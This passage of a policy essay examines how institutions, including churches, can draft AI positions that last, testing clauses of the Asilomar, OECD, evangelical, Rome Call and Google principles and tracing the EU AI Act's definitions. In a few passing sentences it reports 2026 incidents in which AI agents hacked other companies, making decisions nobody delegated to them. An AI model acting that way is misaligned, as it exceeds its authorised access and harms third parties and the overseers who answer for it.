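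Particular tests do become outdated, though. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions that companies used for years to compare models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. If a convention in 2023 had tied a duty to a score of 95%, the duty would never have started, however capable the models became. Drafters should therefore name the ability and let an evaluator choose the current test for it. Open Philanthropy warns, however, that evaluations are not on track for the role that such commitments give them.

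Incidents are easier for non-specialists to count. Schrepel, who thinks no one can write a future-proof AI law, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* that legislators should have to revise the Act once reported incidents, or small companies' compliance costs, pass a set level. But a raw count of incidents grows with use. If one congregation in a hundred has a serious complaint about an AI system each year, a denomination with 200 congregations using such systems will record two complaints, and one with 2,000 will record twenty, though the systems are no worse. Measuring complaints per congregation using AI avoids this problem, but the rate still depends on people reporting, and a new complaints form can quickly double it.

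Harm itself can be the indicator. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would also have had to convince a court that the danger was imminent. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their criticism of the design is fair, because combining such a high threshold with proof of imminence leaves officials very little time to act. Such a threshold would suit a ban better than a duty to investigate.

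The remaining option is to tie the change to a finding by a named body. This suits small institutions because it gives them free access to expertise they lack. A church can't run biological simulations, but it can write "if the national regulator concludes that..." The institution doesn't control that body, which might close, change its criteria or never address the question, so the text needs to name a substitute.

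### When the measurement fails

Anyone with an interest in the result may try to change the number. Companies might spread training over several stages, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. To address this, the 2025 version of the New York bill also covered many models distilled from a frontier model. Similarly, if congregations know that admitting to unattended messages will bring a monthly chore, some will describe their system as supervised. It helps to ask a plain factual question, such as which software sends the newsletter, and to collect the answer for other purposes as well.

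Using two indicators makes gaming harder. Suppose each one misses 30% of the cases that matter and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases that don't, and the errors are independent. A trigger that responds to either indicator misses only 9% of the real cases, but its false alarms nearly double to 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the trigger does. If it only obliges a board to meet within sixty days, a false alarm takes up an evening. If it forces every parish to give up a system it has paid for, one false alarm could turn members against the whole text. Mild consequences should therefore follow automatically, but someone should confirm the reading before severe ones take effect. The EU's presumption of systemic risk has a similar safeguard, since a developer can contest it.

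Honest experts sometimes can't agree on what the evidence shows. In 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the company redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does set out public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check them. But if a position had included the condition "if AI is doing most AI research", its readers would still have been arguing in November 2026 about whether the condition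 had been met.

Delegates can't prevent such disputes, but they can decide beforehand what happens when the evaluator can't say whether the condition has been met. The text can apply the stricter rule until the next assembly or leave everything as it is. A church that fears careless use of AI in counselling will want the stricter rule, while one that fears stifling its parishes will want no change. This is a question of values, so the assembly should answer it, and it can do so in one sentence.

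Fixing how a trigger is measured does not help with a harm that nobody thought to list. A trigger tied to a model's release, for example, does nothing if the harm happens while the company is still testing, as in the 2026 hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Skladany's decision trees would cover more possibilities, but only those a legislator imagined. Like an annex of examples, a list of triggers therefore needs a sentence stating that it adds to the general duties in the text and never limits them. Drafters can also let a board that meets several times a year declare an unforeseen event serious enough to start the same mild consequence as a trigger, such as an inquiry or a report to every congregation.

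## Whether general statements last because they are sound or because they say little

Even a position with annexes, expiry dates and triggers relies on its general duties to cover whatever nobody foresaw, so it matters whether those duties are specific enough to settle actual cases. They seem to last. The OECD (2024) reviewed the AI principles its members had adopted in 2019, before ChatGPT arrived, and concluded that they "remain fully relevant". Defenders of general wording take this as a sign that values change more slowly than tools. Critics reply that a statement nobody could breach cannot go out of date. "AI should benefit humanity", for example, will be as acceptable in 2050 as it was in 2017, because no company would publicly reject it.

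Both sides expect an old general statement to read well today, so finding one that does can't settle the argument. If anything, it slightly favours the critics. Suppose half the sentences in a text have real content and half are empty, and that after ten years four in five of the meaningful sentences still hold up, along with all of the empty ones. The empty ones then make up 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or about 56%, of the sentences that still hold up.

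### A test for empty sentences

A better check is to try to name a specific act, by someone the text addresses, that would violate the sentence. If nobody can, a drafter can learn nothing from how long the sentence has lasted, even if it is true.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains both general statements that are sound and general statements that say little. Under its transparency principle, anyone who operates an AI system should make people "aware of their interactions with AI systems". In April 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling the people they were arguing with. Some of the comments were written as invented characters, including a trauma counsellor. Switzerland belongs to the OECD, and the researchers plainly breached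 this principle, so it is specific enough to rule out real conduct.

Under the principle on inclusive growth, people should use AI in pursuit of "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". The Zurich researchers could say they had done so, since they wanted to find out how persuasive chatbots are. The principle's wording fails because nearly anyone else with an AI system could say the same.

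Asking whether someone could break a clause only shows whether it has content. A breach doesn't make the clause out of date, just as a burglary doesn't make the law against burglary obsolete. Whether it has aged well depends on the four questions about its facts, categories, requests and cases. A clause supports the view that general statements last because they are sound if someone could have broken it and applying it still leads to answers the institution would endorse.

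Failing the test isn't always a fault. Southern Baptists meant their declaration that God alone can create life as a confession of belief, not a rule of conduct. A general sentence can also rank one value above another, as the Lutherans' genetics statement does. But the long life of such sentences isn't evidence that a committee's drafting method works.

### Seven statements, clause by clause

Seven well-known texts from 2017 to 2023 give the test something to work on:

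- The 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California.
- Google's AI principles of 2018.
- The OECD Recommendation.
- The 2019 evangelical statement by the Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC). More than 70 leaders signed its 12 articles, which the commission reprinted in a later guide for churches, ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*.
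- The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories.
- UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted.
- The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution from 2023.

Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is too recent to judge.

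In the table, "held" means that someone could breach the clause and the body has not changed it. "Untestable" means that no identifiable act would breach the clause.

| Text | Deciding words | An act that would breach it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, principle 8 | AI in court must be "auditable by a competent human authority" | Resting a ruling on a chatbot's answer | Held |
| Asilomar, principle 23 | Superintelligence "for the benefit of all humanity" | None | Untestable |
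| Google | No AI for weapons | Supplying software that aims a missile | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Google | No surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Helping a government track dissidents | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| OECD | People "aware of their interactions with AI systems" | Posting AI comments as an invented person | Held |
| OECD | "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the logic | Refusing a loan without a usable explanation | Amended in 2024 |
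| OECD | "human-defined objectives" | Does not apply to a definition | Amended in 2023 |
| OECD | "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" | None | Untestable |
| Evangelical, article 8 | No use of generative AI to "distort truth" | Faking a politician's voice | Held |
| Evangelical, article 11 | AI must never receive "governing authority" | Making a program a minister | Held |
| Evangelical, article 2 | "greater flourishing" | None | Untestable |
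| Rome Call | No acting on bias | Selling hiring software that marks down older applicants | Held |
| Rome Call | Explainable "in principle" | None | Untestable |
| UNESCO | No "mass surveillance" | Tracking protesters with facial recognition | Held |
| UNESCO | "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" | None | Untestable |
| Southern Baptists | "never seeking to willfully deceive others" | Raising money with faked pictures of a disaster | Held |
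| Southern Baptists | "utmost care and discernment" | None | Untestable |

These clauses are examples of each kind, so the totals don't show how common empty sentences are. Classifying all 23 Asilomar principles gives a fairer idea. The nine that someone could plainly breach cover research funding, safety, explaining failures, courts, value alignment, access to personal data, liberty, human control and self-improving systems. Ten, such as the one calling for "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, have no identifiable breach. The other four are unclear, and another reader would probably classify a few more differently.

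Some of the ten can still fail even if no one in particular has broken them. Under Principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. A race could start at any time, and each government would say it was only keeping up with the others.

### Clauses that met their case

The defenders' best evidence is that several clauses seemed like science fiction when people signed them but later applied to real events. Article 11 of the 2019 evangelical statement holds that no one should ever delegate governing authority to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of awarding public contracts. Rama remained legally responsible for Diella, so lawyers could dispute whether Albania delegated any authority, but the article is now relevant to a real case.

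The eighth article has held up even better. It predates the release of ChatGPT by three and a half years, and it forbids using "generative applications" to distort the truth. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The article plainly covers those calls. It also names a kind of technology, which the usual drafting advice warns against.

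Christianity Today (2019) praised the same article for a different reason, calling it "particularly prescient" because of the debates then going on about privacy on social media. In a later guide, ERLC staff wrote advice for a pastor whose church member shares AI-generated misinformation about a public official. They relied on the Letter of James and on honesty in general, and did not cite article 8, although the guide reprints it a few pages later.

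Asilomar's principle on courts was tested in January 2023, when a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over an autistic child's medical costs and included its answers in the ruling. The chatbot supplied reasons, but nobody could audit whether those reasons had produced the answer. The principle covers only an "autonomous system", though, and a judge who types a question into a chatbot could deny that it is one. The requirement for an auditable explanation still makes sense in this case, but it is starting to become unclear which systems the principle covers.

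The principle on human control became relevant in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies, making decisions that nobody had delegated to them. Principle 22, on systems that improve themselves, also applies to current work, now that outside evaluators are measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. A company with no safeguards would breach it, but the word "strict" does little to establish which safeguards are enough.

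UNESCO's ban on using AI for mass surveillance is the clearest case of a firm statement that a member state broke. In 2022 the Moscow police used facial-recognition cameras in the metro to detain known protesters. UNESCO has no power to punish Russia. The ban has failed to change behaviour, but it still stands and does not need rewriting.

The few factual claims in these texts have also held up, mostly because they predict a direction of change without giving a date. The evangelical signatories expected AI that "will far surpass many human abilities", and the Southern Baptists wrote much the same in 2023.

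### Small words that let everyone comply

A short phrase can take the force out of a clause that looks firm. The Rome Call requires that AI systems be explainable "in principle". Developers can't fully explain why a large language model produced a given answer, so without that phrase Microsoft, a signatory, would breach the Rome Call whenever someone used its chatbot. The phrase weakens the requirement so much that it is hard to think of a product that would breach it.

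Under the evangelical statement, any lethal action that AI substantially enables "must employ human oversight or review". A drone that killed someone with no human check at any stage would violate that. But +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, an account that the Israeli military disputed. Even a check that short is a review, though the signatories may well have wanted more. If they did, the requirement fails the question about cases despite its clear wording.

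Asilomar's last principle has a similar problem, because every company trying to build superintelligence says its work is for the benefit of all humanity. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 106,000 people have signed it. A laboratory that went ahead without meeting those conditions would defy the 2025 statement but could still claim to follow the 2017 principle. The institute has never withdrawn the principle, but it had to write a new statement to call for a prohibition.

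The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 has seven resolving clauses, and someone could breach two of them, the clause on deception and the one that commits the convention to "proactively engage and shape" AI instead of responding after the fact. In June 2026 the convention's delegates, called messengers, adopted 11 resolutions, and none of the titles in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) mentions AI. Whether that breaks the commitment is debatable, since the ERLC has published its guide in the meantime. Even a clear breach would have no consequences. Richard Land, who led the ERLC until 2013, explained in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions bind no individual or entity and only indicate where Southern Baptists agree "at a particular time and place".

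The same convention can write firm sentences that name no product. A 2026 resolution on the physical church in a digital age, as printed in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), states that baptism and the Lord's Supper belong in the gathered church and should not be carried out "by virtual or digitally mediated substitutes". A congregation that baptised people through virtual-reality headsets would breach that, and so would one that used whatever replaces headsets. The 2023 resolution is hard to breach because it uses verbs such as "acknowledge" and "encourage", not because it leaves out product names.

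### What happened to Google's pledge

Google's AI principles show that a firm commitment can be dropped once breaking it becomes attractive. The company wrote them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, a section headed "Applications we will not pursue" listed weapons, surveillance, technology likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. The section was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025, but had been removed by February 4.

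Google's revised AI principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). In the *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, Senator Markey's office called another phrase from the announcement, about pursuing AI responsibly, "vague". Neither phrase can be tested, because Google decides what counts as appropriate or responsible.

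Technology had not made the old pledge obsolete. Everyone still knew what a weapon was, and Google could still refuse to build one, but the company no longer endorsed the result. It now argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sundar Pichai had announced the pledge in 2018 and still ran Google in 2025, so the same leadership had changed its mind and the pledge counts as out of date. The employees who had demanded it would surely call this a reversal.

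*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military contracts. It is hard to say whether the agreement would have broken the 2018 pledge, because work on a classified network need not involve weapons and outsiders can't see what it does involve. If nobody can observe a breach, the pledge does the company little more harm than one that can't be breached.

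Turner, another former employee, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". That would be hard to dispute under the 2025 wording, since almost any contract can come with some oversight that the signatory considers appropriate.

This partly supports the critics. Companies have a motive to remove sentences that constrain them but not vague ones, so vague text accumulates. A slow-cycle institution has some protection because it can't drop a commitment quickly. A church, for example, would have to wait for its assembly and win a vote in front of the members who had asked for the pledge.

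### One document with both kinds of sentence

The OECD text allows a better comparison than the others because the same governments wrote its definition of an AI system and its list of values on the same day, and later reviewed both. They revised the definition in November 2023 and the principles in May 2024.

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, as reproduced by Aspen Digital, covered machine-based systems that could, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2023 the OECD changed the definition in five places and gave a reason for each change.

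| 2019 | 2023 | The OECD's reason | Had events overtaken the old wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Chatbots such as ChatGPT pick up objectives in training that nobody programmed | Yes |
| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI is covered | Partly |
| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives" | Input matters, and people or machines may supply it | No |
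| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too | No |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Adds "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing in use | No |

Only the first edit corrected a claim that new technology had made false. The second prevented arguments over whether the definition covered image generators. The old wording arguably covered them already, because the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. The other three edits corrected omissions or imprecise wording dating from 2019. For instance, the OECD's own examples of adaptiveness include recommendation systems that adapt to their users, which were common long before then.

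Still, one false phrase in a definition can do a lot of damage, because every duty in the document depends on the definition. If it covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a developer could argue that the principles didn't apply to a chatbot. Governments also wanted the definition for their own laws, so they agreed to correct it before finishing the general review. The committee approved the new wording on October 16, 2023, and the OECD's Council adopted it on November 8. The EU then used the revised definition in its AI Act.

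None of the five values disappeared in 2024, and the reviewers found that each "remains relevant". Most of the changes were additions:

- **Inclusive growth** gained a reference to environmental sustainability.
- **Human rights and fairness** gained privacy in its heading, a duty to address misinformation that AI amplifies, and a reference to misuse.
- **Robustness and safety** gained a duty to have ways of overriding, repairing or safely shutting down a system that behaves badly.
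- **Accountability** took over the passages on keeping records and managing risk, and gained labour rights and intellectual property.

The duty about shutting systems down followed discussions of people losing control of AI, including at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A reader could have derived it from the 2019 requirement that systems be safe, but the governments evidently didn't want to rely on that, which shows that general wording can leave gaps. The new sentence is specific enough to pose a problem for a company that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company can't later switch off the copies, though the qualifier "as appropriate" leaves room for an exception.

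The transparency principle changed in a different way. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and the logic behind it. Under the 2024 version, everyone affected should get plain information, also covering the sources of the data, but only "where feasible and useful". People who suffer harm should still receive information that lets them challenge the result, but the text no longer requires that information to be plain or to cover the logic.

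The OECD presents this as a clarification, and in some ways the duty is now broader, but it is also much harder to breach. The reviewers acknowledged that putting explainability into practice is complex, and a bank that used a large language model to assess loans might have nothing plain and accurate to tell a rejected applicant. The 2019 sentence assumed that someone could explain how the system had reached its decision, even though it read as a pure statement of value. As systems became harder to explain, the governments kept the value and loosened the duty.

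The defenders are right that governments still wanted fairness, privacy and accountability after ChatGPT, and the critics are right that one of the more demanding sentences lost some of its force. Both results fit the narrower claim that a sentence dates faster the more it assumes about what AI systems can do. The definition assumed a lot, the explanation duty a little, and the disclosure duty almost nothing, since a company always knows whether it has put a chatbot on its website.

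The review deserves some caution because the OECD was assessing its own work. It found progress on all five values, largely by counting national policies that fit under each heading. It counted more than 300 under inclusive growth, including a French programme that helps small companies adopt AI. If a policy like that counts as compliance, it is hard to see how a country could fail. Seventeen respondents answered the question about the opportunities of advanced AI and seven answered the one about its risks. Some governments reported trouble turning the principles into practical measures because of their "high-level and wide-ranging nature", which is also the critics' complaint.

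The OECD quoted its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, as saying that the revised version would help policymakers "keep pace with technology". The next report to the Council is due within five years of the 2024 revision. After that, the text requires a report only every ten years, which is longer than the document has existed.

### Why seven texts can't settle it

Hindsight affects every mark in the table. Anyone who knows about the New Hampshire calls will notice the words "generative applications" in article 8 and pass over the sentences around it. The marks also depend on which breaches the marker can think of, so someone who doesn't follow court cases may call a clause on courts empty when someone who does will find a breach of it.

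Seven texts is a small sample, and they aren't independent. The OECD's principles influenced several national strategies, and the Southern Baptist resolution quotes the evangelical statement, so several texts may have lasted because they share the same wording.

Famous texts are also more likely to have survived, or at least to have left a copy. Nobody keeps a list of the AI statements that small denominations and trade associations adopted in 2018 and quietly deleted. Google's withdrawn pledge is included here only because employees and reporters cared enough to notice. In *Nine months later*, an early assessment of the evangelical statement, ERLC was pleased that the statement had "circulated widely". Wide circulation is a sign of influence, but a statement can also circulate widely because it offends nobody.

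"Held" also means different things for different texts. The OECD's governments reviewed their values one by one and kept them, which is real evidence that the values held. Nobody has the job of amending the Asilomar principles, so their survival shows little more than that the institute has kept the web page online. The Southern Baptists meet every year and could have replaced their resolution, but leaving an old text unreviewed does not amount to endorsing it again.

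### Asking other people to apply the text

A better test would measure how often readers agree when each applies an old text to new cases alone, so that the person making the argument isn't also the judge. It could show, for example, whether other Lutherans draw the same conclusions about AI from the genetics statement as the ELCA's staff did.

To run this test, a researcher would collect perhaps forty real events that happened after the text was adopted, half chosen by its defenders and half by its critics. Sixty people would then judge whether each event breaches the text, complies with it or falls outside it. Thirty of them would have the text in front of them, while the other thirty would work without it, using only their own sense of right and wrong.

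Simple percentages would mislead here, because readers of an empty text will agree almost perfectly that nothing breaches it. Researchers usually correct for agreement by chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) ÷ (1 − *p_e*)

Here *p_o* is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds a breach. Suppose two readers make a yes-or-no choice on each of 100 events and agree on 84. If each finds a breach in half the events, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.68, which is respectable. If each finds a breach in only one event in ten, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is 0.11, which is barely better than guessing.

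A sound text should produce a high kappa and a fair number of breaches. An empty one should produce almost no breaches, in which case kappa means little and the number of breaches is more informative. A text that sounds firm but leaves the decision to its readers should produce many breaches and a low kappa. The group without the text matters just as much, because nearly everyone condemns faking a president's voice. If both groups agree equally well, the article on generative AI added nothing to what people already believed. To answer the fourth question, the researcher would also have to ask members of the institution whether they endorse the results.

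No one seems to have published such a study of any of these seven statements, but two experiments come close. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas about software. Some were told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and their decisions did not differ noticeably from those of the people without the code. This is discouraging for general principles, although the study measured what people would do and not whether they agreed about what the code required.

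Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring agreement in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They had three AI models judge whether chatbots' answers complied with the rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Agreement among the three, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. OpenAI's rules are far longer and more detailed than any church statement, and the judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Human readers might agree more or less often than the models did, and a one-page resolution might not score higher.

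Before the vote, a drafting committee could run a small version in an evening with twenty volunteers and ten invented cases. It could also give half the volunteers a rival draft. If the volunteers split evenly over whether a pastor may send a condolence letter that software wrote and the pastor only signed, the committee has found a vague word it can still change.

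## Which definitions, categories and forecasts failed first

When a committee replaces a vague word in its draft with something more detailed, someone will object that details go out of date. Defossez and Napier (2026) make a version of this objection in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, arguing that the Act puts systems into fixed categories although the systems keep changing, so legislators will have to patch it repeatedly. Others accept that some details age badly but think the rest can last. For example, the Act also bans companies from building facial-recognition databases out of pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet, and no AI release since has made that specific ban harder to apply.

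Texts from 2016 to 2022 forecast what AI would be able to do, defined what counts as AI, and sorted AI systems into categories with different duties. The forecasts were the easiest to prove wrong, but few rules depended on them. One category determined who had any duties at all, so its failure could have done far more damage.

### What experts expected in 2016

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found no sign that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and said a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". It was written by a panel of 17 for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that appoints a new panel of experts every five years. Six weeks later, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates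 science policy across federal agencies. In it, the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council thought general AI was at least decades away.

| Claim in 2016 | Who made it | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad human-level intelligence is "very unlikely" within 20 years | White House | The 20 years end in 2036, but "very unlikely" already looks wrong |
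| Each application typically takes years of specialised research | Stanford | False, since one model can translate, write code and draft contracts |
| People will concentrate on work that machines do less well, such as complex reasoning and creative expression | Stanford | AI produces new mathematics and a good deal of commercial writing and illustration |
| Techniques will advance gradually, without sudden jumps | Stanford | The 2026 panel called the pace unprecedented |
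| Driverless cars will make traffic jams obsolete by about 2030 | Stanford | Nowhere near |

The third AI100 panel reported in November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel found that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. It also found that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were emerging.

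Whether the White House forecast has failed outright depends on how one reads "broadly-applicable intelligence". Anyone who includes manual work can still defend it, because no robot can clean an unfamiliar house as well as a person can. But the officials had reason to doubt it in 2016, and the reasons are in their own report. They cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and then gave a 20-year forecast on the covering letter. They also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. A researcher who put the chance at exactly 50% over those 24 years, and thought it equally likely to arrive in any year it hadn't already, would have given it this chance over 20 years:

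1 − 0.5^(20/24) ≈ 44%.

That is hard to call very unlikely. A researcher who expected the breakthrough to come late would have given a lower figure, but could have got down to 5% only by putting almost all the probability into the last four years. The officials did warn that such surveys were highly uncertain, and they were following what they took to be the private-sector consensus, as most institutions would.

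The Stanford panel expected too little from AI in desk work and too much from AI in driving. A church that had read the report in 2016 and decided to make bolder forecasts would have been even more wrong about driving, so a drafter can't fix a forecast just by making it bolder or more cautious. It is safer to leave the forecast out, or to word it as loosely as the European Parliament did in a 2017 resolution on robots, which stated that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. That statement has held up, mainly because it gives no date and commits nobody to anything.

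The White House officials instead argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears about superintelligent AI were justified, so those fears "should have little impact on current policy". If they were right, the policy could remain valid even if the forecast failed. Some of their advice, such as building up expertise inside agencies, has lasted in this way. But in 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, which nobody would have done if they had still thought that general AI was a distant concern.

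The claim about specialised research failed first. It described the field accurately in 2016, when an engineer who had built a program to recognise tumours had to start more or less from scratch to build one that recognised spam. A committee checking a draft for predictions can easily miss sentences in the present tense, but anyone who puts one into a text with a ten-year life is predicting that it will stay true that long.

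### The EU's list of techniques

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI partly by how engineers build it. An AI system was software that used at least one of the techniques listed in an annex and that could, for objectives defined by people, generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex had three groups:

- Machine learning, including deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots.
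- Approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, such as the "expert systems" of the 1980s.
- Statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods.

The draft's list of techniques would have held up well, though such a list looks likely to date. ChatGPT and its rivals and successors use deep learning, so every leading model released since 2021 would have fallen under the first group. The draft also already included "content" among the things a system might generate. If engineers had invented an entirely new technique, the Commission could have added it to the annex with a delegated act.

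Legislators replaced the list for other reasons. Some governments and much of the industry thought it covered too much, because its statistical and optimisation methods could include a route planner or a fairly ordinary spreadsheet. The member states wanted to drop those methods, which were the third group on the list. The European Parliament wanted a neutral definition in line with international usage. The final text uses the OECD's revised wording, which distinguishes an AI system by whether it "infers, from the input it receives" how to produce its output. Defossez and Napier note that the recitals, which explain the law, exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

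The new wording is more elegant, but someone has to decide what "infers" means. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on that question, which exclude, for example, simple tools that forecast a price by averaging past prices. Legislators also gave up the ability to change the definition without a new law. The Act might have been easier to keep current with the list of techniques.

### A vocabulary from July 2022

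Technical standards often go into more detail than laws. ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, had the bad luck to publish their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. It defined an AI system as an engineered system that generates content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

The last few words also appeared in the OECD's 2019 definition and the EU's 2021 draft. Governments corrected the OECD definition in 2023, and the EU dropped the words too. The ISO text kept them, and European standards bodies adopted it in 2023, so a company in Europe can find one definition in the standard and another in the law. This does little harm in practice, since hardly anyone would argue that ChatGPT isn't AI, but it would matter more if a contract or procurement rule depended on the standard's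 exact wording.

The committee also distinguished narrow AI, which handles defined tasks, from general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks to a satisfactory level, and classed the systems of the time as narrow. The two definitions are still usable, but within months ChatGPT arguably met the committee's definition of general AI, whatever people now mean by artificial general intelligence. Drafters can keep a distinction like this valid by defining the terms without classifying current products.

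In 2025, three years after ISO published its AI terminology standard, its national members were still working on an amendment titled "Generative AI". The committee began the amendment ahead of the standard's regular review, which is due by 2027, but the standard still went at least three years without official definitions of the most discussed terms in the field.

### Robots as electronic persons

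In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robots and civil law that asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" might be responsible for repairing damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because it could let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission never took it up, and in October 2020 Parliament voted 626 to 25 for a resolution that called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.

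This suggestion is a poor example of an AI position becoming obsolete, though people often cite it as one that aged badly. AI systems didn't change between 2017 and 2020 in any way that made it unworkable, and if anything they have since become more like the autonomous agents the members had in mind. Opponents won the argument about who should pay, and the 2019 election had also replaced more than half the members, so this was mostly a reversal.

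Other parts of the resolution did go out of date. Its list of a smart robot's features included "at least a minor physical support", meaning a body, which the AI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 don't have. A law built on that list would have covered a robot lawnmower that learns the shape of the garden but missed the systems that now worry regulators most. By 2020 members were writing about "physical or virtual" devices and processes, so the fix took three and a half years and came before ChatGPT.

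The resolution also demanded that it always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand. Nobody could have met this demand even in 2017. Four months earlier, the White House report had explained that this typically can't be done with machine learning. A trained model may have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and although engineers know every one exactly, there are too many to interpret. The demand failed because Parliament left out something specialists already knew, not because of later events.

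### Sorting AI by what it is for

The most damaging mistake was in a part of the EU's draft that named no technology. The Commission sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the maker states in its instructions and advertising. It banned a short list of practices. It put other purposes, including sorting job applications and marking exams, on a high-risk list that brought duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots, the only duty was to tell people they were talking to a machine, and almost everything else had no new duties.

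The EU regulates many other products this way, and the approach fits AI if, as the Stanford panel wrote in 2016, engineers build each system for a particular task. It doesn't work when a company sells one model for general use. An office can use the same model to write a birthday card, which is harmless, and to rank job applicants, which is high-risk. The model's maker has no high-risk purpose to declare. The office has one, but it can't inspect the training data or test the model properly, and it may have only three employees.

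Legislators took more than two and a half years to work out an answer:

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council, circulates a compromise | Outside the Act, unless someone gives the system a purpose that the Act covers |
| May 2022 | France, the next chair, revises the text | Duties if customers might use the system for high-risk purposes |
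| December 6, 2022 | The Council agrees its position, six days after OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The Commission must decide within 18 months of the law's start how the high-risk duties apply |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position | Duties for the makers of the underlying models, whatever the use |
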